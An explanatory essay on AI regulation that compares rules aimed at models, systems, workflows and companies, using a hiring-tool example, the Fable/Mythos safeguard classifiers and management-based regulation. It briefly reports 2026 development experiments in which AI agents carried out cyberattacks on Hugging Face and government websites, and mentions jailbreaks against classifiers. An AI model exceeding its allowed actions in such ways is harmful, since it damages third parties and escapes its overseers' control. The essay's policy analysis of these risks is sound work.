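# Regulating AI by Workflow or by Model: Why Some Proposals Govern Process Rather Than Model Internals

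## What a rule on AI can attach to: model, system, workflow or company

AI regulation has grown fast and has little unity. Legislators in US states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), which complains that the media describe all of it as "AI legislation". Two of the paper's examples differ both in purpose and in what they attach to. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerns bias in automated decisions about people and attaches to software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. California's SB 53, from 2025, applies to companies that train very large models, and its concern is catastrophes that the most capable ("frontier") models might cause.

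Much of the dispute over how to regulate AI is about what the rules should apply to. A government can regulate a trained model, the product built around it, the way an organisation works with that product, or a whole company.

### One hiring tool, taken apart

A firm that receives far more job applications than its recruiters can read might subscribe to a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool compares each application with the job description and returns a score and a short summary, and a recruiter picks people to interview from those with the highest scores. The vendor rents access to the language model behind the tool from the company that trained it. The model is general-purpose, so it can draft a letter or translate a contract as well as grade a CV.

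The *model* is the trained network, a file of numbers (weights) used to turn inputs into outputs. Its *internals* are those weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes each application. The *AI system* is the model plus whatever makes it usable for screening, such as the vendor's standing instructions, a filter that strips out names, the link to the firm's database, and the page where the recruiter reads the scores. The *workflow* is the whole sequence of steps, by people and machines, from the job advertisement to the offer or rejection letter, including any second look at a low score and any way for an applicant to object.

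A *developer* builds a model or system, and a *deployer* uses one in its own work. European law calls the developer a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the EU AI Act's official definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. The vendor and the company that trained the language model are therefore both providers (the vendor is a "downstream provider"), and the hiring firm is the deployer.

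*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang et al., 2025) notes that a deployer becomes a provider in law if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. A personnel department that starts ranking applicants with the office chatbot may become one without noticing. Older hiring software raised this problem less often because its makers built it for one task, often with the customer, and both could foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know that anyone is screening applicants with it.

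Suppose the tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, and so turns away many parents who took time off. The cause might be in the model's weights, if it learned from its training text that gaps are a bad sign. It might be in the vendor's instructions, if they tell the model to reward continuous experience. Or the scores might be tolerable as a rough first sort, and the harm might come from recruiters who are short of time and have stopped opening the low-scored files. A rule that addresses one of these causes can leave the others unchanged.

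The line between model and system is also less settled than these definitions suggest. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which merely describe a model as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. Under that definition, a vendor changes the model if it retrains the weights on past applications, but only the system if it rewrites the instructions. The EU's legislators drew a similar line in a recital to the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, under which a model needs something more, such as a user interface, to count as a system. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), instead defines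 an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system", in nearly the words that the EU uses for an AI *system*.

Such wording can decide who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chatbot application whose developers were convicted over obscene output. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce it. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. Those disclosures did not change the model, in which the data may well have stayed embedded.

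### Trigger, duty and evidence

Arguments over "model-based" and "use-based" law tend to conflate three questions: what fact triggers the rule, whose conduct it governs and how, and what would satisfy an inspector that the organisation has complied.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes a law's trigger from its substance. Evidence needs separate treatment because the same duty can rest on very different proof. A law might oblige the hiring firm to have a person review every rejection. An inspector might accept a written policy as proof, or might ask for logs of how long recruiters spent on each file and how often they overturned the score. A firm that rubber-stamps the scores would pass the first check and probably fail the second.

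A rule can use facts about a model's training to decide when it applies, but regulate how the developer works. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic), and a late amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The developer of a covered model would have needed a safety plan describing how it would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid those harms.

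SB 53, which did become law, has the same mixture. According to the bill digest at CalMatters, a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The law also requires transparency reports, reporting of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Curl and Rozenshtein report that the state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework. Most of what SB 53 requires is procedure, though people usually classify it as a law about models.

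As an example of a company trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. They also describe a hybrid in which a single model above 10^26 operations would bring all of the developer's conduct under supervision, including matters not directly related to that model, such as staff vetting.

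### Purposes and steps

Use-based regulation applies to AI used for particular purposes, such as hiring or lending, while workflow-level regulation requires particular steps, such as review, logging, notice and appeal. The two are easy to confuse because lawmakers often adopt them together.

A rule can restrict what AI is used for without prescribing a procedure, or prescribe a procedure regardless of use. The EU AI Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This rule restricts a purpose and prescribes no steps, so an employer can't comply by adding a reviewer. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, requiring developers to follow procedures whatever their models are for.

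The usual pairing has a practical basis, since legislators can hardly say which steps make sense until they know the task. A right of appeal is useful to a rejected applicant but means very little to someone who has asked the same model for a children's story. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, is a typical example. It would have applied to any AI system that makes decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to employment, banking, healthcare and similar goods, or on the terms of that access. Developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments (analyses of whom a system might harm and how to prevent it).

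Deciding which uses a rule covers can be as hard as deciding which models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under HB 1709, a shop advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. EU lawmakers instead listed "high-risk" uses, including employment. The duties for these uses will apply only from 2 December 2027, after an amendment that came into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

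An older option is to regulate conduct rather than the purpose or the steps. Dean Ball defends what he calls conduct-level regulation in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post on Hyperdimensional. He argues that fraud is fraud whatever tool the fraudster used, and that lawmakers should amend existing law only where AI exposes a gap. For the screening tool, that would mean relying on the law against discrimination in hiring, which long predates software for ranking applicants.

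### Model-level rules that never open the model

Few of the measures described as "regulating the model" involve studying the network's internals. A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, which a regulator can find in a developer's records. In a behavioural test, an examiner gives the model inputs and checks its outputs. For the hiring tool, an examiner without access to the model's weights could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a gap in employment and compare the scores to see whether the gap affects them.

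Wang and Barocas divide the technical measures that regulators use into resources used in training (compute, data) and properties of the model (results on capability and safety tests). A regulator can apply both without examining the model's internals. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before public release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm. A developer could have attempted this assessment with behavioural tests alone.

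A regulator could also make rules about a model's internals, for example by requiring the developer to document what the weights contribute to decisions and report it before deployment. This would require much deeper access than a behavioural test, as well as methods for interpreting what the examiner finds. Objections to inspecting internals therefore do not necessarily apply to other model-level rules, and evidence that compute thresholds work badly has no bearing on the value of inspecting internals.

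Test results can also depend on whether the examiner tests the language model alone or the vendor's tool built on it. The model might score the paired applications even-handedly while the tool skews the scores, since instructions and retraining can change a model's behaviour markedly. The hiring firm would then learn little about the product it had bought from the model's results.

### Before release, before use, during use, after harm

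Rules also differ in when they apply. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules that apply before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. They see the most promise in the second kind. A trained algorithm is a mathematical object, so an inspector can run it on sample cases before it is deployed, whereas nobody can write out a human recruiter's way of judging people and test it before the recruiter starts work. Judging by outcomes alone can also punish bad luck. In their example, a lender's defaults depend partly on who happens to apply and on the state of the economy.

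A regulator doesn't have to check compliance at the time a rule applies. It could forbid training on certain personal data, for example, and investigate only if skewed decisions turn up years later. This avoids the cost of inspecting everyone but lets some harm happen first.

Their scheme suits a lender that trains its own model for a single purpose. The hiring example has two separate moments before deployment. The developer releases a general-purpose model, and the firm decides, perhaps a year later, to use the vendor's tool on applicants. A rule that applies *before release* can require the developer to test the model and publish the results. A rule that applies *before use* can require the firm to write an impact assessment, or to try the tool on old applications whose outcome it knows.

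Rules that apply *during use* cover the recruiter's review, the logs, the monitoring of scores and the reporting of incidents. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators should focus on these rules, because certification before release would have to anticipate every tool and setting a system might meet, including tools not yet invented. Duties tied to release also leave a gap because developers have to disclose very little about models they use only internally, sometimes for sensitive work such as automating AI research (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

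Liability, the duty to compensate, applies *after harm*, though the prospect of a lawsuit also gives firms a reason to take care beforehand. Victims bear the loss first and then have to find a lawyer, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part in the decision. Rules that apply in advance have weaknesses too. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* explains that they typically do nothing to compensate injured people, and that they tend to assume an organisation will use the technology and only needs to fix it, when sometimes it would do better not to use it at all.

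### Three positions and what divides them

Some people argue that governments should regulate how organisations use AI, by identifying risky uses and prescribing the steps organisations must follow in each. Others would regulate the model, because a flaw or dangerous capability in it can pass into every product built on it. For frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, and look at each company's conduct as a whole.

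The first disputed question is how much anyone can prove about a model's behaviour in use by testing or inspecting it beforehand. The second is whether required procedures reduce harm or merely produce "symbolic compliance", which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) defines as adopting the expected documents and reviews without materially changing practices or risks. The third is what each approach costs the organisations that must follow it, and whether any public body has the staff and knowledge to enforce it.

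## The case for regulating how organisations use AI

Advocates of regulating use rely on three independent arguments. The first is that the same output may be harmless or criminal depending on what someone does with it. The second is that an organisation can't justify a decision about a person merely by explaining how its model works. The third appeals to legal tradition, in which courts punish the burglar and not the maker of the crowbar. These arguments would justify quite different laws.

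### Harm depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) dispute the assumption, which they find throughout the AI community, that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They argue that most questions about safety cannot be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An attacker asks a language model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open the attachment. Many honest emails read the same way. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the attacker has no reason to show either to the model. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. To prevent this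 by training the model to refuse, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing.

The phishing attacker doesn't need a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, because nothing in the request breaks a rule. Developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but that wouldn't stop this attacker.

Disinformation works in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. So even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context.

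They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of dangerous web addresses, which engineers have been improving for a couple of decades. A developer that relies on the model's own refusals will turn away some honest users and still help some attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They exclude harm to people who rely on bad legal or medical advice from a chatbot, and agree that studying the model makes sense in those cases. They also allow exceptions within misuse for content that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

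The essay's list of exceptions originally included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture agreed. The correction accepts this but adds that developers may still reasonably refuse to generate any nudes, because that sacrifices little compared with refusing to write emails. The test therefore depends on how much a refusal sacrifices. Where a developer can refuse everything that resembles the harmful request and lose little, safety is to some extent a model property, and the essay's title overstates its case.

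The argument also provides less support for regulating deployers than its popularity among advocates of use-based rules would suggest. People who use AI for phishing will not comply with a requirement to complete an impact assessment. The organisations that could act on the argument are email providers, social media platforms and model hosts, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want hosts to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These measures would not require a hiring firm to let rejected applicants appeal.

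### Where the 2024 argument has dated

Some of the essay's factual support no longer holds. On biological weapons, the essay argued that the relevant information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. But when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that models of this class could give malicious actors help that they could not get from other sources such as search engines. In one of Anthropic's tests, the models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

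Results from November are more mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams worked with its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model clearly does much more than a search engine, but the low feasibility scores give some support to the older argument that having a plan is far from having a weapon.

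The claims about hacking have held up less well. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said to watch for AI that could carry out an entire attack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. They also reported that openly released models added little risk in automatically finding software vulnerabilities. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing models that excel at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and can perform several other stages of an attack. Those models are not openly released, so they don't directly refute the earlier finding, but nobody can now assume that AI adds little risk in this area.

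More capable models also complicate the phishing example. A model that writes one email has no context beyond that email. An attacker who hands the whole operation to an AI agent has to give it access to the fake login page, the list of victims and the stolen passwords, which together provide most of the context that the 2024 model lacked. The attacker can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces, but then has to do more of the work.

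Still, the central observation is valid. Anthropic now also says that the same queries can be beneficial from a security professional or a biologist and dangerous from someone else, and it has built two products around that fact.

### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz attributes the whole difference between the two to Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

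Anthropic explained the mechanism when it launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. The same happened if someone seemed to be collecting answers to train a competing model. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

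The company has changed these settings repeatedly:

- In April 2026 it gave an early Mythos model only to a small group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release, then launched a public version less than three months later.
- US export controls soon forced it to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable had a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak behind the government's action in over 99% of cases.
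- In August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, because they were catching too many harmless requests. It still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

The August change illustrates the trade-off in the essay's correction about intimate images. At launch, Anthropic had sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, accepting a broad refusal in order to release the product early. The broad refusal was a serious drawback in a product that Anthropic also wanted to sell to scientists.

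Fable and Mythos are a nearly ideal example for advocates of regulating use. An inspector who had only the weights could not tell which product she was examining. A compute threshold would treat the two identically, as would a test of the model with its safeguards off. The public's exposure depends on the classifiers and the choice of customers, both of which lie outside the weights.

The counterargument is that the developer, Anthropic, builds the classifiers, sets their sensitivity and chooses who qualifies for Mythos. A bank that subscribes to Fable does none of this, so a law that covered only deployers would miss the safeguards that matter most here. Those safeguards are needed only because of what the model can do, and a developer that published its weights could not rely on users to keep the classifiers running.

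The reply seems right to me within its limits, but it does little to help anyone who wants to regulate only the model's weights.

It supports rules on the AI system and on how the developer runs it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the legal principle of the "least cost avoider", which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For Fable, that is very probably Anthropic. They also argue that a company can judge an account from its whole history more easily than it can judge a single query. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

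### Explaining a model does not justify its decisions

The hiring firm with the screening tool is not trying to hurt anyone, and the argument from misuse has little to offer its rejected applicants. They want to know whether the firm treated them fairly. An obvious answer is to make the model explain itself, and many legislators have tried to require that. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that such an explanation would often leave the question of fairness open. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

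1. The law seldom wants explanations for their own sake. It wants a way to judge the basis of a decision against standards such as non-discrimination and due process.
2. Machine-learning models can frustrate this in two ways. A model is *inscrutable* if people can inspect its rules but can't understand them. It is *non-intuitive* if people understand the rules, but the rules rest on statistical relationships that make no sense to them.
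3. Existing laws and technical methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability. US credit law, for example, makes lenders give reasons for a refusal, and computer scientists can build simpler models or pick out the factors that mattered most in a decision.
4. A description of a rule doesn't show that the rule is acceptable. People usually get from one to the other by intuition, often without noticing.
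5. Intuition can pick out rules that are obviously good or bad. But people value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have thought of, and those tend to look neither right nor wrong, only strange.
6. To judge a strange rule, one has to ask why the rule is what it is, and that means examining the process behind the model's development.

Suppose an analyst finds that the screening tool marks people down for gaps in employment. Most recruiters will immediately have a view on that, since they may think that skills go stale or think of parents who took time off. If she finds instead that the tool prefers CVs that list hobbies before education, the rule is clear, but nobody can say whether it is fair. It might track something useful about applicants, it might be an accident of the data, or it might be a proxy for nationality, since CV conventions differ between countries.

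To settle this, it would help to know which past applicants the vendor used as examples, whether it counted someone as a success for being hired, for staying two years or for being promoted, and which alternatives it tried and dropped. More detail about the model's arithmetic would not settle it. Selbst and Barocas want organisations to document such choices, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They claim only that a record of due care can *sometimes* justify a model's rules, and the qualification matters because a vendor can carefully document a bad decision.

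Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that people cannot rely on the explanations being true, which weakens the case that they are better than none. The prevailing methods produce an explanation after the model has made its decision, and the factors they give may not be the ones that produced it. Babic and Cohen call these methods "insincere-by-design". Two different explanations may also fit the same decision.

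Both faults could harm an applicant. Suppose the firm tells her that she had too little management experience. She spends two years managing a team, applies again and gets the same score, because the score had depended on something else. The explanation did not help her plan, and it would not help a court decide whether to blame the firm. Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction that significantly affected them. If Babic and Cohen are right, a company could have given an explanation in that form without revealing the actual reasons. The legal argument does not settle how far newer techniques can recover the actual causes of a model's output, which is a technical question.

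Babic and Cohen, however, favour *interpretable* models, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, whose workings people can follow directly. They accept that in medicine and elsewhere this sometimes means using a less accurate model, and would rather have legislators face that trade-off openly. The hiring firm could take their advice by replacing the language model with a points table for qualifications and years of experience. A law that required this would regulate the choice of model rather than the workflow.

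Selbst and Barocas offer more support for regulating process, but not quite for the position that advocates of use-based rules usually defend. They want to examine how a model was developed as well as how it is used. In 2018 that was often manageable, because a lender might have built or commissioned its own credit model. When a firm hires with a vendor's tool that runs on another company's language model, the firm can record how it chose the tool and the vendor can record its instructions and tests, but only the company that trained the model knows what went into the weights. Anyone who takes the argument seriously will therefore want documents from developers, and will find it hard to accept a law that leaves development unregulated.

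### Conduct and tools

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Matt Perault (2025) recommends leaving development alone and bases his case on history. He points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. If a person attacks someone with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't create separate rules for making hammers. Legislators also didn't burden the technical protocols behind the internet, the web and email. Engineers built freely on those protocols and were liable if their products broke the law.

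Perault concludes that governments should enforce the laws they already have on fraud, civil rights, unfair trade practices and competition, none of which makes an exception for AI. He concedes that this may take money, for instance to train prosecutors and help agencies share information. He also argues that rules on development would hurt "Little Tech", his name for start-ups that compete with the large platforms. Start-ups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, as a big company can.

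a16z has a commercial interest in this. It makes its money by investing in technology companies, start-ups among them, and lighter duties on those that develop AI would tend to make its investments more valuable. That doesn't make Perault wrong, but it is a reason to check his history, which is selective. Governments regulate how companies make cars, medicines and aircraft, and in many countries a manufacturer needs approval before selling them. The hammer is a good comparison only if AI models are more like hammers than like medicines, and that is the point in dispute.

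Other advocates use different comparisons, which lead to different laws. *How should AI be regulated?*, a Substack essay, reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor. On this view, it is better to regulate the blender, the vehicle or the dialysis machine than the motor inside. But a blender is a product, and rules on blenders bind the manufacturer. The equivalent for the hiring tool would be a duty on the software vendor. Under Perault's hammer comparison, responsibility would fall on the firm that misused the tool.

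An article in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, as a precedent. Congress passed it before algorithms were common in healthcare, and it has constrained AI tools that handle patient data without singling out any technology. It is probably the best of the precedents for workflow regulation, because it not only punishes people after a leak but also makes hospitals and insurers assess risks to their electronic records and control who can see them. The Fortune article that argued against certification before release likewise compares AI to driving and practising medicine, which governments regulate in detail, though drivers and doctors both need a licence before they start.

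Wang and colleagues note that for years before ChatGPT, regulators applied sector-specific rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. The claim that existing law can apply to AI is therefore well founded, though it is less clear whether that law covers enough. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews is an encouraging example because it targets those who trade in fake reviews, not the companies whose models could have written them. But officials had to write a new rule to do this, and the harm it addresses is easy to describe.

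Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think that relying on old law is itself a problem. They borrow the idea of "technical debt", the accumulated shortcuts in software that make each later change harder. Governments build up "regulatory debt", they argue, when they stretch laws written for other purposes and industries to cover new technology. AI companies train their models on data from the web and from data brokers, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. Because Congress never properly regulated those markets, they argue, a law that covers only AI would rest on a weak foundation. They want Congress to rework the whole regulatory structure and set up a new expert agency, which is close to the opposite of what Perault wants from much the same body of law.

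### What the advocates would require, and of whom

Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise the usual case for use-based rules as a defence of innovation, since developers stay free to experiment without licences or complex technical standards. Perault's proposal fits that description well. It places no routine duty on the hiring firm, which could keep using the tool as it liked until someone showed that the firm had broken the law. Rejected applicants would still have difficulty finding out about the software.

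Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, also wants to protect developers, but he proposes an alternative to the rules he opposes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard warns that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. He would instead regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, so a hospital could face heavy duties.

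Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc of New York University are more pessimistic about the technology. In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), they argue that hard guarantees from AI itself are practically impossible, so society has to put guardrails on its use and consequences. They draw on their experience with DBOT, a system of several AI agents that values companies in the manner of a well-known finance professor. Each agent has a simple job, such as comparing a company with others in its industry, and the valuation comes out of their interaction. Dhar and Sedoc say that legislation and monitoring by companies are both urgently needed. If nobody can make the model reliable, the people around it have to catch its mistakes, so this view gives no reason to want light rules for deployers.

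Howell (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Perault even more. They say developers have a moral duty to bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, and regret that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

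The label "use-based" is therefore a poor indicator of how demanding a law will be. Dean Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, has drawn attention to the argument that use-based rules can sound more market-friendly than rules on models but cover far more activity.

Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in every version of this case that concentrates on deployers. AI companies ran badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) emphasise in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that this happened during research, development and testing, before the companies had released the models involved. Dhar and Sedoc cite Anthropic's disclosures about government websites as evidence for guardrails on use, but there was no deployer to regulate,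 so a rule that began with the first customer would have come too late for incidents of this kind.

A defender of workflow rules can answer that a developer testing a model is also an organisation using AI. Legislators could require the developer to isolate its experiments, log what its agents do and have someone ready to stop them, all without inspecting the model's weights. MacCarthy and Beier's own proposal, that policymakers oversee the creation of scientifically based research protocols, is also a rule about process. But it regulates AI development, contrary to the promise in Perault's title to leave development alone.

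## How a rule about process works

A government that wants hiring firms, software vendors or AI laboratories to work more carefully can prescribe a particular step, such as having a second recruiter read every application the software marks down. Or it can use *management-based regulation*, which requires each firm to identify its own risks, choose its own precautions and show an inspector what it did. Most of the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses are management-based.

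### Four ways to write a rule

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a scheme in 2018 for sorting safety rules in hazardous industries. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts a rule by whether it commands a *means* (something the firm must do) or an *end* (something it must achieve or avoid). It also asks whether the rule targets one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the problem as a whole ("macro"). For the tool that scores job applications, the four combinations might look like this:

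| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Design standard: the vendor must strip names and photographs from applications before scoring them. | Performance test: two applications that differ only in an employment gap must score within two points of each other. |
| **Macro** | Management-based regulation: the vendor must find out whom the tool might treat unfairly, plan how to prevent it, and keep checking. | General duty: nobody may discriminate in hiring. |

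Perault's proposal to enforce existing law and leave development alone belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, which the National Academies label "general duty/liability".

Workflow rules can fall into more than one category. A law that makes recruiters open every low-scored file governs people rather than software, but it is as prescriptive as a design standard because it gives the firm no choice about that step. Arguments against fixed standards for models can therefore also apply to fixed steps for people.

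### Why fixed standards struggle with AI

Law professor Cary Coglianese and computer scientist Colton Crum apply the grid to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They call both kinds of micro rule "guardrails" because a guardrail keeps traffic on a route known in advance. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog wander but protects people only if someone is holding it.

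A fixed standard works best when the products it covers stay fairly stable and cause similar problems, and when the regulator understands why those problems occur. AI products differ in how engineers build and train them and in what people use them for, so they cause different kinds of harm. Coglianese and Crum compare a self-driving test car that struck and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, social media feeds that a London coroner said contributed to a 14-year-old girl's suicide, and a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. A single design requirement or test would probably not have covered all three.

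The products also change, as developers reconfigure models or feed them new data. General-purpose models make this worse. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and Crum compare such a model to a Swiss army knife that can reshape its own blades. The model's uses often surprise even its developers, and a regulator, who usually knows less than they do, is unlikely to be able to list those uses in advance.

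A fixed rule can also backfire. If a regulator bans developers from using any data on race, a model may still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and without that data developers will find the discrimination harder to detect.

Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for some uses of AI. They think it reasonable that an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other car brake. A performance test can even suit a general-purpose model if a company has built it into a product with one well-defined job, such as checking the citations in a legal document. But that test may no longer be enough if the model is given more to do. In their example, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, then lets it answer customers' questions about allergens. A test of whether it records orders correctly would not detect dangerous answers about peanuts.

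They also accept a few prescriptive rules where the right response is obvious. For instance, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm himself.

These concessions clearly apply to the screening tool. It does one job and returns a number, so a regulator could test it with paired applications. Such a test would still be incomplete, because it would find only the problems its designers thought of. A test for employment gaps would not detect the tool's preference for CVs that list hobbies before education. The case against relying on fixed tests is much stronger for a model that thousands of firms use for thousands of purposes.

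A regulator that knows too little to write a good standard, though, may also fail to recognise a bad plan. Under management-based regulation, officials do not need to know every product in detail, but they still have to judge what firms show them. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators will need money, technical tools and very able staff.

### Plan, do, check, act

The usual template for a management-based rule is the "plan-do-check-act" cycle, also known as the Deming cycle. A firm plans its precautions, carries them out, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and begins again. Governments already require something similar of food processors and chemical plants, whose facilities vary too much for one set of instructions to suit them all.

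A careful firm might do all this voluntarily. A law makes it a duty, and one that an inspector can check, because each step has to leave a record. For the vendor of the screening tool, the duty might run as follows:

1. The vendor identifies possible harms. It writes down what the tool is for, who uses it, how it could fail and who would suffer. An inspector can ask for the list and for the research behind it. If career breaks do not appear on it, she can ask why nobody thought of them.
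2. It assigns controls. For each harm it chooses a precaution, such as "red-teaming" (having people deliberately try to make the system misbehave), and names the employee responsible. The inspector can ask for the plan and for the reasons behind the choices. A rule of this kind may oblige a firm to consider a technique and explain its decision without obliging the firm to adopt it.
3. It keeps records of its data, training and tests. The inspector can ask for this material itself, and check whether the vendor's summary is accurate.
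4. It monitors the tool in use, for example by giving recruiters and applicants a way to report problems. The inspector can ask for the complaints and for what the vendor did about each.
5. It revises the plan when something new turns up. The inspector can ask for the dated versions and compare them with the complaints. Two years of complaints beside a plan that has never changed would need some explaining.
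6. It submits to audit, by officials or by an outside firm. Audits may be routine, but Coglianese and Crum also suggest emergency audits when a regulator learns of a dangerous defect.

Coglianese and Crum use the Arizona crash to show what an outside reviewer might add. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is easy to say in hindsight, but a reviewer could also have asked how the company knew that its safety drivers were watching the road, which a test of the software alone would not cover.

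Lawmakers also have to decide how much to demand, and from whom. Coglianese and Crum propose first asking whether a human doing a similar task would warrant regulation. If not, the regulator should ask what the worst outcome of using AI would be. Bad film recommendations might lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, whereas a robotic pizza-delivery car might run somebody over. A product with a bad record might face more frequent monitoring, or its developer might need the regulator to approve its plan.

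Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may produce the required documents only as a formality. The steps above let an inspector notice this, but only if inspections take place.

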